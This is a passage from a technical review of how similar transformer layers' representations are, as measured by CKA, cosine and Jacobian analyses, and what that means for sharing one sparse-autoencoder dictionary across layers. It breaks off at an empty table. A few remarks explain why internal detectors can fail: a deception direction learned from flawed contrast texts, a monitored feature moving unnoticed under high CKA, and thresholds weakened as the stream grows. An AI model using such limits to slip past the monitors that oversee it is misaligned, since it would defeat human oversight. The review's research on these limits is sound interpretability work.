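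Transformers also show blocks of similar layers. In *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021), Phang, Liu and Bowman further trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that its later layers formed a cluster of similar representations. When they repeated the training with a different random seed, the later layers of one copy also resembled those of the other, probably because both started from the same pretrained weights.

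Lee, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models*, compared six base models with versions trained to reason. They used CKA to place each layer on a single axis according to which other layers it resembled. The overall profile of these positions stayed mostly the same after the training, and the larger changes fell within one run of neighbouring layers that covered 15% to 35% of the network. The researchers then copied those layers into a sibling model trained to follow instructions. Its accuracy on 87 maths problems rose by 3.2 percentage points on average, so a local change in a similarity profile can reflect a difference in what the layers do.

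### Scores in current language models

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, computed linear CKA for every pair of layers in thirteen language models with 1.6 to 14 billion parameters. They counted the pairs that scored at least 0.8. Eight of the models show the range:

| Model | Layers | Neighbouring pairs at 0.8 or above | Other pairs at 0.8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 25 of 25 | 300 of 300 |
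| SmolLM3-3B | 36 | 35 of 35 | 555 of 595 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | 34 of 35 | 336 of 595 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 30 of 31 | 182 of 465 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46 of 47 | 200 of 1,081 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 |

Usama and Jung stress that high-scoring pairs of distant layers outnumber high-scoring neighbouring pairs by 3.6 to 15.9 times. Much of that difference arises because there are more distant pairs to begin with. A model with 26 layers has 300 distant pairs and only 25 neighbouring ones, so Gemma's ratio of 12 is the highest possible. The share of each kind of pair that passes the threshold is more informative. In all thirteen models, more than 90% of neighbouring pairs pass, while the share of distant pairs that pass ranges from 18.5% to 100%. Size doesn't explain this range, since SmolLM3-3B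 and Qwen3-4B have similar parameter counts and the same number of layers but fall near opposite ends of it.

Distance in depth is also an imperfect guide to how similar two layers are. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first three layers and the last nine belong to one group of similar layers, although the middle of the network lies between them. However, these scores come from coarse data. The researchers averaged all the token vectors in each of 512 short texts before comparing layers, so a feature that fires on one token in a hundred would hardly affect the scores.

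In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) used different text and less averaging, and saw a similar contrast between two of these model families. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, all the layers except the first and last were alike. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had more sharp transitions, with two large groups of layers in the middle.

The most extreme blocks come from a masked diffusion language model, which starts from a text made up of blanks and fills in some of them on each pass. Miele, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling*, analysed a 12-layer model of this kind on held-out web text, compared individual token vectors, and averaged the scores over five stages of the filling-in process:

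| Layers compared | Linear CKA |
|---|---|
| Within layers 1–5, average | 0.808 |
| Within layers 6–12, average | 0.998 |
| One layer from each block, average | 0.060 |
| Layers 4 and 5 | 0.938 |
| Layers 5 and 6 | 0.162 |

A single layer separates two groups of layers with very different representations, and CKA shows almost no change across the later group. Miele and colleagues therefore replaced the later layers with one block that the model applies repeatedly, initializing that block with the weights of layer 6. With 4% of the original number of training steps, the converted model outperformed one of the same design that they had trained from scratch.

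Representations in other masked diffusion models change more gradually from layer to layer. In *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied the 32-layer LLaDA-8B-Instruct on ten grade-school maths problems. The token-wise cosine similarity between neighbouring layers averaged 0.930, with the largest change between the embedding and the first layer. Similarity then fell gradually with the distance between layers, and CKA showed the same smooth pattern.

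A cosine of 0.930 is an angle of about 22 degrees, which is small for one layer but adds up over many. If each layer turned the vectors in a direction unrelated to the previous turns, the cosines would multiply, and ten layers would bring the similarity down to $0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$. High scores between neighbouring layers are therefore weak evidence that one dictionary could cover the whole network.

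Similarity scores are also weak evidence that layers are interchangeable. When Zhong and colleagues removed one layer at a time, LLaDA's accuracy on the ten problems fell only from 70% to an average of 60.9%. Removing four consecutive layers cut it to 28.8%, and removing eight caused a complete collapse. Usama and Jung halved the depth of Llama-3.1-8B by grouping similar layers, keeping one layer from each group and briefly retraining the model. Perplexity (the exponential of the prediction loss, so lower is better) was 35.25 when they kept the layer that changed its input most, but 449.88 when they kept the layer most similar to the rest of its group.

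### Longer vectors make later layers look alike

Lawson and colleagues found that activation vectors grow longer with depth, which helps explain the high scores between late layers. When a layer adds a vector at right angles to the stream, a longer stream vector turns less. Adding a vector of length 3 turns a stream vector of length 4 by about 37 degrees, for a cosine of 0.80, but turns one of length 12 by only 14 degrees, for a cosine of 0.97. Two late layers can therefore score higher than two early ones even if every layer adds a vector of the same length.

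*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) measured how much vectors lengthen across the layers of small language models built like GPT-2, with 12 layers and 125 million parameters. Averaged over five training runs, vectors became 1.59 times as long between layers 1 and 6, and 1.74 times as long between layers 8 and 11. Sun and colleagues (2025), cited by Usama and Jung, trace such growth to the position of layer normalisation. In most current models, each layer takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input but adds its output to the original. The sum keeps growing, and deeper layers come closer to leaving it unchanged.

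The stream's growth also weakens features written by earlier layers. If layer 8 writes a vector and later layers neither reinforce nor cancel it, its length stays the same while the stream around it grows by a factor of 1.74. Layer normalisation then rescales the stream, leaving the vector at about 57% of its former strength. Its direction is unchanged, but a detector with a fixed threshold on the rescaled stream could stop detecting it.

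### What the tuned lens assumes

The first hint that directions change between layers came from attempts to read a model's prediction before its last layer. The logit lens applies the model's final step, the unembedding, to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. The unembedding turns a vector into a score for every possible next token. The logit lens gives sensible predictions in the last few layers but mostly not in earlier ones.

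The tuned lens, which Belrose, Furman and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\text{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Here $W_U$ is the unembedding and LN is the final layer normalisation. Each layer $\ell$ has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and offset $b_\ell$, trained to make the scores match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The idea is that each layer uses its own basis, so its vectors need converting before the unembedding is applied. The corrected predictions are far more faithful than those of the logit lens.

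This success does not by itself show that directions drift. Suppose a model stored "the text is French" along the same vector $v$ at every layer, and only the last layer converted $v$ into higher scores for French words. The logit lens would fail at every earlier layer, and the tuned lens would fix it by learning to map $v$ to French words, even though $v$ was the same at every layer. Oskin makes the related objection that a lens reads a state, and the state is the same whether the model turned old content towards the output or wrote the answer anew.

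### How far concept directions turn

A more direct approach is to find a concept's direction at every layer and compare the results. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, did this for 17 concepts, including negation, sarcasm, formality and deception, in 29 language models. For each concept and model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Collect 250 pairs of texts (249 for one concept) in which one text expresses the concept and the other is similar but doesn't.
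2. At every layer, average the residual-stream vectors at the last token of each text, separately for the two groups. Subtract one average from the other and scale the result to length 1. This gives the concept's direction $u^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$.
3. Divide the depth of the network into segments.
4. For each segment, compute the entry-exit cosine $|u^{(\text{start})} \cdot u^{(\text{end})}|$, which is 1 if the direction is the same at both ends and 0 if the two are perpendicular.

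*The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) divides the layers into segments based on how well each layer separates the two groups of texts. The separation score is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The score often has several peaks across the layers, and the segment boundaries are at the low points between them. On average, a concept has 2.21 segments per model.

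The entry-exit cosine averaged 0.285, equivalent to an angle of about 73 degrees. It was below 0.5 for 91.5% of the 493 concept-model pairs, and below 0.1 for 15.4%. Model averages ranged from 0.103 for GPT-2 to 0.489 for Qwen2.5-3B.

Sampling noise probably explains only a small part of this. Henry split the pairs of texts in half and estimated the direction separately from each half at the same layer. The two estimates had an average cosine of 0.970 across seven models. For an eighth, Gemma-2-2B, the cosine was only 0.760, so its results are less reliable. Henry notes that this check used the layer where the concept is easiest to separate, whereas a segment begins where separation is poor and the estimate is noisier. A fair baseline would therefore be lower than 0.970, though it is unlikely to be near 0.285.

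How the layers are divided into segments matters more. Short segments leave less room for a direction to turn, and Henry found a correlation of −0.53 between a segment's length and its entry-exit cosine. Different settings for finding the segments would therefore change the average cosine even if the models stayed the same. The order of averaging also affects the result. Averaging over each concept's segments first and then over all combinations gives 0.285, while pooling all the segments gives 0.342. The largest turn between two neighbouring layers depends much less on the segmentation, and its cosine averaged 0.62, or about 52 degrees.

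The choice of endpoints also limits the result's relevance to dictionaries. At the start of the first segment, the model has hardly processed the text, so there may be no "sarcasm" feature yet for a later one to match. Directions are steadier once a segment ends, with the cosine across the boundary averaging 0.828 where there was a further layer to compare. Henry didn't measure whether the direction then persists to the output.

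The directions affect the model's later representations. Removing a concept's direction just after a segment ended reduced the separation between the two groups at the last layer by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for a random direction. But how well a label describes its direction depends on the texts used to find that direction. Human raters accepted only about 63% of the judged pairs for deception, because many of the supposedly neutral texts expressed the opposite of deception. The deception direction therefore reflects a contrast between opposites, and may not be a reliable alarm for deception itself.

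### Does a layer turn a direction or add to it?

A concept's direction can change between layers even if its original vector stays in the residual stream. Suppose the difference between activations on French and other texts is $v$, of length 1, after layer 5. Layer 6 keeps $v$ and adds a perpendicular vector $w$, also of length 1, whenever the text is French. The difference is now $v + w$, which has a cosine of 0.71 with $v$. If further layers add three more perpendicular vectors of length 1, the cosine falls to $1/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.45$. The stream still contains $v$ at full length, so a latent with direction $v$ would still detect French.

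A layer that adds new vectors while keeping $v$ is different from one that cancels $v$ and writes $w$ in its place. A shared-direction dictionary can handle the additions by keeping its latent for $v$ and using other latents for the new vectors. After a replacement, its latent for $v$ stops activating. Henry's cosines cannot distinguish the two cases, because scaling every direction to length 1 discards how much of $v$ remains.

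Oskin's small models give evidence on both sides. A set of concept directions turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next, but they turned together. Oskin fitted a single rotation to roughly 250,000 token vectors, without using the concepts, and applied it to the concept directions. It predicted the directions at the next layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93, compared with 0.76 for assuming no change.

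The best single rotation accounted for only 33% of the change in the token vectors themselves between layers 1 and 6, and 38% between layers 8 and 11. Most of the vector at the end of each stretch was new content that no rotation of the earlier vectors could produce. As a control, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers, and the method recovered it perfectly. The concept directions can therefore turn almost rigidly at each step while the stream changes mostly by addition.

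The linear part of a layer's output links the two. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that about three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the vector it receives. If the layer adds $Ah$ to $h$, then a feature vector $v$ becomes $v + Av$. When $Av$ is perpendicular to $v$ and 55% as long, the sum points 29 degrees away from $v$ but still contains all of $v$. A layer could produce the same turn by partly erasing $v$, and the fitted rotation would be the same because it ignores changes in length.

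In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin also tested whether a vector keeps its direction by writing vectors into a model at different depths and measuring how much of each direction remained at the output. A vector written before the second layer kept about a tenth of its direction, while one written in the last third of the network kept up to eight tenths. Between the bottom two layers and the top one, the residual stream carried vectors largely in their original coordinates. This suggests that layers in the middle of the network add to the stream rather than replace its contents, at least for vectors that an experimenter puts there.

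Bhattacharya and Kolli (2026) applied the same kind of decomposition to six larger, instruction-tuned models. According to Oskin's account, they used orthogonal Procrustes alignment to split each layer transition into a rotation and a remainder, and the remainder was largest at the final transition. They warned that their rotations might be no smaller than the one between two unrelated sets of axes, in which case their size would be weak evidence of what the model had learned. In a stream of 768 dimensions, a rotation between unrelated axes has a distance from the identity, $\|R - I\|_F$, of about 39. Oskin's 29-degree turn has a distance of 13.9, which is clearly smaller than chance would produce.

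### Early layers change directions most

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed each layer's Jacobian, $J_\ell = \partial h_{\ell+1} / \partial h_\ell$, a matrix that gives the change in the stream after the layer for any tiny change before it. A layer that did nothing would pass every change through unaltered, so its Jacobian would be the identity matrix. The study used 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and three models: Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B.

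Their most useful measure here is self-alignment, which compares the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly with the 64 output directions in which those responses appear. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and about 0.016 if they are unrelated. In Llama, it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. So the strongest responses come out in almost entirely new directions in early layers, but largely stay in the input directions in late ones. The other two models had similar profiles.

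Late layers preserve directions mainly because the residual stream passes through them. When Fernando and Guitchounts subtracted the identity matrix from each layer's Jacobian to isolate the layer's own computation, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 at every depth. But the size of that computation relative to the whole Jacobian fell with depth, from 0.963 to 0.518. This fits a residual stream that grows with depth and that later layers alter less and less.

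Training creates much of the pattern. Before training, OLMo's self-alignment averaged 0.64 in the early layers, 0.95 in the middle and 0.98 in the late ones. After training, it averaged 0.43, 0.65 and 0.86. The architecture alone preserves directions quite well from the second layer on, so their instability in the early and middle layers comes from training.

They also found that about 98% of the Jacobians' eigenvalues are complex. These come in pairs, each describing a plane in which the layer rotates vectors as well as stretching or shrinking them. But a matrix of random numbers with 4,096 rows and columns would have about 99% complex eigenvalues. The percentage alone doesn't show that training produced any special rotation, or that the rotation angles are large.

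These results are about nudges, whereas a feature direction describes a difference between whole groups of inputs. Still, they agree with Oskin's experiment on written vectors, in different and much larger models. Both suggest that a dictionary with fixed directions is more likely to work in later layers than near the input.

### High CKA and large rotations in the same model

If a later layer is a rotated copy of an earlier one, CKA is exactly 1, whatever the angle. Three rotations of 29 degrees in the same plane add up to 87 degrees, so a direction could end up almost perpendicular to its original orientation within three layers, and CKA would still be 1. Oskin's shared rotation suggests that concept directions in a real network can come fairly close to this idealised case.

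CKA can also stay at 1 when only one feature changes direction. If a feature moves from $v$ to a new direction, and both directions are at right angles to all the other features, which stay put, then every dot product between inputs is unchanged. In superposition, where feature directions overlap, such a move would change the dot products a little. A CKA score close to 1 is therefore compatible with all the features having moved, or only the one that a safety team is monitoring.

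Henry cites a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in which the geometry of 171 emotion concepts was stable across layers, especially from the early-middle layers to the late ones. The geometry could be stable even if all 171 directions changed from layer to layer, as long as the angles between them stayed the same. For example, fear could stay close to anxiety and far from joy while the directions for all three changed.

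Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-3B gives no evidence that directions move less in the model with higher CKA scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, Usama and Jung counted 407 of 496 pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8. Yet Fernando and Guitchounts found almost no self-alignment in its early layers, and Henry found an average entry-exit cosine below 0.5. Qwen2.5-3B preserved concept directions best of all the models in Henry's study, but only 370 of its 630 pairs of layers reach a CKA of 0.8. The comparison is rough because the studies used different texts and different tokens.

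The evidence on directions is still limited. Oskin's estimate of a shared rotation comes from models with 125 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than the largest current ones. Henry's study covers more models, but it left out four larger ones for lack of memory, and it relies on 17 concepts and on texts that language models wrote.

Another problem is that researchers chose these concepts in advance. "Formality" may be a mixture of many features, such as long words, polite forms of address and the absence of slang. If early layers mainly represent the vocabulary and later ones the relationship between writer and reader, the average difference between formal and informal text will change direction with depth even if no single feature does. Crosscoders test more directly whether features change direction, because they learn a separate direction for each latent at each layer.

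## What does a high or low similarity score say about a shared dictionary?

CKA does not reliably predict whether one dictionary could serve two layers, though computing it takes far less work than training a dictionary on them. Two sets of activations that contain the same 4,096 features can score 0.11, while two layers that share only one of their 21 components can score 0.998.

*Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (2026) compares CKA with feature tracking in a transformer that processes images, across 12 layers and 120 passes through the training data. CKA captured the general trend as representations moved away from an early reference layer, but it did not show that individual SAE features found at that layer developed in quite different ways.

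### The same features can get a low score

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) worked out what linear CKA measures when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Let $z_t$ be the list of strengths of the $n$ features on token $t$, where there are $T$ tokens. Two networks with $m$ dimensions store these features as $x_t = Az_t$ and $y_t = Bz_t$, where column $i$ of each matrix is the direction of feature $i$. The networks therefore contain the same features and differ only in the directions they use.

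CKA starts from the dot products between tokens, and for the first network these are

$$x_s \cdot x_t = z_s^\top A^\top A\, z_t = z_s^\top G_A\, z_t$$

The Gram matrix $G_A = A^\top A$ holds the dot product of every feature direction with every other one. $G_B$ does the same for the second network. CKA's numerator multiplies matching dot products from the two networks and adds up the results:

$$\sum_{s,t}(x_s\cdot x_t)(y_s\cdot y_t) = \text{Tr}(S\,G_A\,S\,G_B), \qquad S = \sum_t z_t z_t^\top$$

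Liu and colleagues assume that the feature strengths are white, which means that they average zero, have equal variance and are uncorrelated with each other. With many tokens, $S$ is then close to $T$ times the identity matrix. The factors of $T$ cancel between numerator and denominator, leaving

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) \to \frac{\sum_{i,j} (G_A)_{ij}\,(G_B)_{ij}}{\|G_A\|_F\ \|G_B\|_F}$$

This is the cosine between the two Gram matrices, treated as long vectors. The formula no longer contains the feature strengths, so the score compares only how the two networks pack their features. It is high if features whose directions overlap in one network also overlap in the other. Liu and colleagues prove that RSA has the same limit when it applies Pearson correlation to tables of dot products.

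Suppose the two networks chose their directions independently, so that every entry of $A$ and $B$ is a separate draw from a normal distribution with variance 1. The numerator equals $\|BA^\top\|_F^2$. That matrix has $m^2$ entries whose squares average $n$, which gives $m^2n$. For the denominator, the $m$ diagonal entries of $AA^\top$ have squares averaging $n^2+2n$, and the other $m(m-1)$ have squares averaging $n$. The total is $mn(m+n+1)$, so the expected score is about

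$$\frac{m^2 n}{mn(m+n+1)} = \frac{m}{m+n+1}$$

With 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, this is $512/4{,}609 \approx 0.11$. Liu and colleagues simulated 200 random pairs of projections at each setting, with 1,000 features and 16,384 inputs, and the scores closely matched the formula.

The two networks can have a low score even if neither has lost information. A result from compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, guarantees that the features can be recovered if few enough are active at once. Random projections need $k\ln(n/k)$ dimensions, up to a constant factor, when $k$ of the $n$ features are active. If 32 of the 4,096 features are active on each token, the formula gives about 155 dimensions, and 512 is more than three times as many.

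Differences in compression can even make a pair of networks that shares fewer features score higher than a pair that shares more, an effect that Liu and colleagues call rank inversion. Suppose two networks have 4,096 features each but share only 70% of them. Only shared features contribute to the numerator, so the expected score is 0.7 times what it would be if the networks shared all their features. In 1,024 dimensions it is $0.7 \times 1{,}024/5{,}121 \approx 0.14$, which is higher than the 0.11 for two networks with identical features in 512 dimensions. Liu and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations where the networks had 1,000 features each and shared between 70% and 100% of them.

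White feature strengths are close to the worst case, though. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, reached nearly the same formula from a different problem, in which neuroscientists record only some of an animal's neurons. In their version, the number of features gives way to the participation ratio,

$$\gamma = \frac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

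where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the $i$-th underlying component. The ratio is 4,096 if 4,096 components vary equally, and much lower if a few of them dominate. For two perfectly aligned networks with 512 recorded neurons each, Chun and colleagues' approximation gives 0.11 at $\gamma = 4{,}096$ but 0.91 at $\gamma = 50$. Real features probably lie well away from the white case, because some are much stronger or more common than others and many occur together. The score then depends mostly on the strong ones.

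### Sparse autoencoders can recover some of the lost similarity

If superposition lowers the score, comparing recovered features instead of raw activations should raise it. Liu and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 1,024 features, of which 32 or 64 were active at a time. They trained an SAE on each network's activations and used linear regression to measure how well one set of latents predicted the other. The latents matched substantially better than the raw activations did, and the match approached the result of a decoder trained on the true features when there were enough dimensions to recover them.

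They also compared layers of pretrained image models from the DINO and CLIP families. For most of the 630 pairs of layers, one layer's SAE latents predicted the other's activations better than its raw activations did. Part of this advantage came from the training objective, which rewarded each layer's latents for reconstructing the other layer's activations as well as its own. There were also twice as many latents as neurons to predict from. The comparison is consistent with superposition in real networks, but it doesn't cleanly measure how much superposition lowers the score.

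In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained their SAEs separately and used a score that pairs individual units by correlation, which makes it far stricter than CKA. For example, a neuron that mixes three features equally has a correlation of only 0.58 with a neuron that represents one of them alone. In pairs of toy networks with 64 possible features, replacing neurons with SAE latents raised the score sharply when the networks had 16 or 32 neurons but lowered it when they had 8, perhaps because the 8-neuron networks had learned few features in common.

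Results on full-sized image classifiers were also mixed. Longon and colleagues trained each of two architectures twice from different random starting weights. In a vision transformer, latents matched better than neurons at both layers tested. In ResNet50, a convolutional network, they matched better at a deep layer but worse at an intermediate one. When Longon and colleagues used regression instead of pairing, one network's latents generally predicted the other's neurons better than the first network's neurons did. But predicting latents from latents almost always worked less well than predicting neurons from neurons. They suspect that the errors of the two SAEs add up. A poor match between two dictionaries can therefore come from the dictionaries, even when the networks share their features.

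### Layers of one residual stream are not independent projections

The score of 0.11 applies to networks with independently chosen feature directions. Two layers of the same residual stream are not independent in this way, because the later layer's vector is the earlier one plus whatever the layers in between have added. If those layers leave every feature's direction unchanged, then $B = A$ and CKA is exactly 1, no matter how many features the stream holds.

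The same calculation can be extended to a stream that keeps its old contents and adds to them. Let $B = A + C$, where $C$ gives each feature an additional, randomly chosen vector that is $\varepsilon$ times as long as the original on average. With $r = m/(m+n+1)$, the expected score is about

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{1+\varepsilon^2 r}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

For 4,096 features in 512 dimensions, this gives:

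| What the layers in between do | Cosine between a feature's old and new direction | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Add vectors half as long as the old ones | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Add vectors of equal length | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Add vectors twice as long | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Erase the old vectors and write new ones | 0 | 0.11 |

In the first three rows, the old vectors are still present, so a dictionary trained at the earlier layer could still detect the features, though it would need more directions to rebuild the new part. Two layers can therefore have a CKA of 0.29 even if every feature remains in its original direction. The low score does indicate that the layers have added or replaced a lot, since crowding alone can't lower it when directions stay the same.

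The low similarity scores between distant layers of models such as Qwen3-4B are a reason to expect that a dictionary from one layer will reconstruct the other poorly. They give little evidence about whether the two layers represent different features, or whether a crosscoder would work.

### Different features can get a high score

The opposite error is easier to produce. Suppose two layers share one component with a variance of 100. Each also has 20 components with a variance of 1, and none of these is correlated with any component of the other layer. CKA weights each match by the product of the two variances, so

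$$\text{CKA} = \frac{100 \times 100}{\sqrt{100^2 + 20 \times 1^2}\ \sqrt{100^2 + 20 \times 1^2}} = \frac{10{,}000}{10{,}020} \approx 0.998$$

The score is almost perfect although 20 of the 21 components differ. If we remove the shared component from both layers, CKA falls to 0. The average canonical correlation, which does not depend on variance, is $1/21$, or about 0.05. The Procrustes similarity is $100/120$, or about 0.83.

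CKA is 0.998 whether or not the two layers suit a shared dictionary, because a component here is a pattern of readings across tokens, and a layer can store that pattern along any direction. If both layers use the same 21 directions, a dictionary built on those directions could reconstruct both, but 20 of the directions would carry unrelated information at the later layer. If the later layer uses new directions for its 20 weak components, the first layer's dictionary would miss a sixth of the later layer's variance.

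CKA is so insensitive to weak components because it squares their variances. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) shows mathematically that when one component changes completely and the others stay the same, CKA falls in proportion to the square of that component's variance, while Procrustes similarity falls in proportion to the variance itself. In the example, replacing one weak component would lower CKA by $1/10{,}020$ and Procrustes similarity by $1/120$. The drop in Procrustes similarity is more than 80 times as large, though neither drop would be easy to notice.

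A bound from *AttnDiff* (2026), a method for identifying which model another was derived from, helps explain why neighbouring layers score so high. Let $\varepsilon$ now stand for the relative change in the centred table of dot products between inputs. Then

$$1 - \text{CKA} \le 2\varepsilon^2$$

A layer that changes the table by 10% still scores at least 0.98 against the layer before it, and one that changes it by 20% scores at least 0.92. Scores this close to 1 are hard to compare. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) looked for transitions in what a network does using dips in the CKA between consecutive layers, but found that the values were often too uniformly high for the dips to be informative.

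### A few tokens or images can determine the score

A dominant component is common in language models. The first token of a text often develops massive activations, a few values many times larger than the rest. According to *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025), these are the main reason that middle-layer representations become compressed, with most of their variance in a few directions. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the massive activations to one layer. After that layer, the affected token's vector stays highly consistent from layer to layer, even for very different texts. As in the 0.998 example, one very strong component stays nearly the same across layers, and the rest has little effect on the CKA score.

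A single token can keep CKA high even when every other token's vector changes. Suppose 10,000 ordinary tokens have vectors of length 1, spread evenly over 100 directions, and the first token has a vector of length 100. The sum of squared readings is 100 along each ordinary direction and 10,000 along the first token's direction. CKA squares these sums, so the 100 ordinary directions contribute $100 \times 100^2 = 10^6$ and the first token contributes $10{,}000^2 = 10^8$. If the first token keeps its vector at a later layer while all the other vectors become unrelated to their earlier values, CKA is still about 0.99.

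Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found the same kind of distortion in image classifiers. They had earlier linked the long blocks of similar layers in large networks to a shared first principal component. Most images had small values along this component, but some had values orders of magnitude above the median. Within each network, these dominant images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one copy of a network and white backgrounds in another copy trained from different starting weights.

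Leaving out the most dominant 10% of images eliminated the block structure in all three copies tested. In one copy, leaving out 1% was enough. A high score throughout a block therefore reflected how the network processed a small group of images with a similar background. Nguyen and colleagues also prevented the blocks by penalising the first principal component during training, without making the classifiers less accurate on new images.

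A dominant component can also make similar layers look different. Suppose two layers share all 20 of their components with a variance of 1, and the later layer adds a new, unrelated component with a variance of 100. CKA is then

$$\frac{20}{\sqrt{20}\ \sqrt{20 + 10{,}000}} \approx 0.04$$

although nothing from the earlier layer has changed. The masked diffusion model that Miele and colleagues analysed, with scores near 1 within its later block and near 0 between the two blocks, could fit this explanation. If layer 6 wrote one very strong component that later layers kept, the scores would look much the same. They would also look the same if layer 6 reorganised the whole representation.

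Noise has a similar effect. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) proves that adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two identical representations can push their CKA close to 0, if the inputs far outnumber the original representation's dimensions.

To address this, researchers can compute the score with and without the dominant part. *LastOPD* (2026), for example, compares the layers of two language models and repeats the comparison without the largest 1% of channels (coordinates of the activation vector). In the five models it examines, the largest channel is on average 32 to 83 times as active as the median one. A simpler check is to leave out the first token of each text. If the score changes a lot, it mostly reflected the removed part.

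### Networks can change their scores and keep their behaviour

In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) studied how CKA changes when some vectors in a set are all moved the same distance in the same direction. They proved that CKA between the original and altered sets tends to a limit as the distance grows, and that this limit is usually small if only a small fraction of the vectors stay in place. In one test with 20,000 points in two separate clusters, moving one cluster away from the other soon brought CKA below 0.2, although every point kept its neighbours and the clusters stayed apart.

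Layers of a language model make this kind of change whenever they write a new feature. For example, layer 10 might add the same vector $w$ to the stream at every French token. A shared-direction dictionary could represent this with one additional latent, and the old latents would respond exactly as before if $w$ is orthogonal to the encoder's existing directions. But if $w$ is long enough, CKA between the stream before and after layer 10 could be close to 0.

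Davari and colleagues then trained a small image classifier to produce whatever CKA scores they wanted while keeping its outputs the same. The original was 85.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% for a version with maximal similarity between all its layers and 85.4% for one with minimal similarity. They could also make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3% and 85.7%. In the version with maximal similarity, they found that training had moved a group of images from one class far from the rest, which is consistent with the theorem.

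*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for language models. Training with a penalty on similarity lowered the CKA between models, but their outputs remained very similar, as did the gradients of their prediction loss (the direction in which a small change to the activations would alter the loss fastest).

The training objective for these networks rewarded changes in their similarity scores, which ordinary training does not do. Davari and colleagues say that some of the problematic changes may not arise in many applications. But their experiments show that a network's behaviour does not determine its similarity scores.

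### Too few tokens inflate the score

CKA is also biased upwards when there are few inputs and many dimensions. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. If both representations have $p$ dimensions and there are $T$ inputs, it simplifies to

$$\text{CKA} \approx \frac{p}{p+T+1}$$

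With 1,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, two sets of random numbers would score about 0.80. Lowering that to 0.05 would take about 78,000 tokens. The inflation comes from the diagonal of each table of dot products, where each input is compared with itself. These entries are always positive, so they match even if nothing else does.

This matters for some scores between language model layers. Usama and Jung applied their threshold of 0.8 to scores computed from only 512 vectors per layer. For random data with the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, the formula gives 0.89, which would pass. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer directions, so the inflation is probably much smaller. With 512 vectors, random data confined to 50 dimensions would score only about 0.09. Still, a fixed threshold is hard to interpret without knowing what unrelated layers would score.

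One standard correction is debiased CKA, which replaces the usual sums with estimates that leave out the diagonal. Its average for unrelated data is close to 0. The other is to shuffle the inputs of one layer, so that each token's vector is paired with another token's, and see how much the score falls. When Murphy and colleagues compared image classifiers with brain scans of people viewing 720 pictures, shuffling the scans hardly changed ordinary CKA. Debiased CKA was 0 for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for some brain regions when the scans were in the correct order.

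*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrects a similarity score by calibrating it against the scores of many shuffled pairings. For CKA, the corrected score closely matches the debiased version, and the method also works for measures whose bias has no known formula. Using more inputs also helps. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models and found that linear CKA was stable with about 10,000 or more images.

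Superposition still lowers scores after this bias is removed, even with unlimited tokens. Chun and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for both, and on artificial data it recovered the true score of 1 from a small sample of neurons. It treats each neuron as a random draw from a much larger population, which is doubtful for a residual stream with a few massive channels. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* found that the estimator's scores varied widely around 0 on unrelated data.

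### What each shared dictionary requires, and how to test for it

We can state what a shared dictionary needs in terms of the matrices $A$ and $B$. Column $i$ of $A$ is the direction of feature $i$ at one layer, and column $i$ of $B$ is its direction at the other.

| Dictionary | What it requires | CKA if the requirement holds | Most relevant test |
|---|---|---|---|
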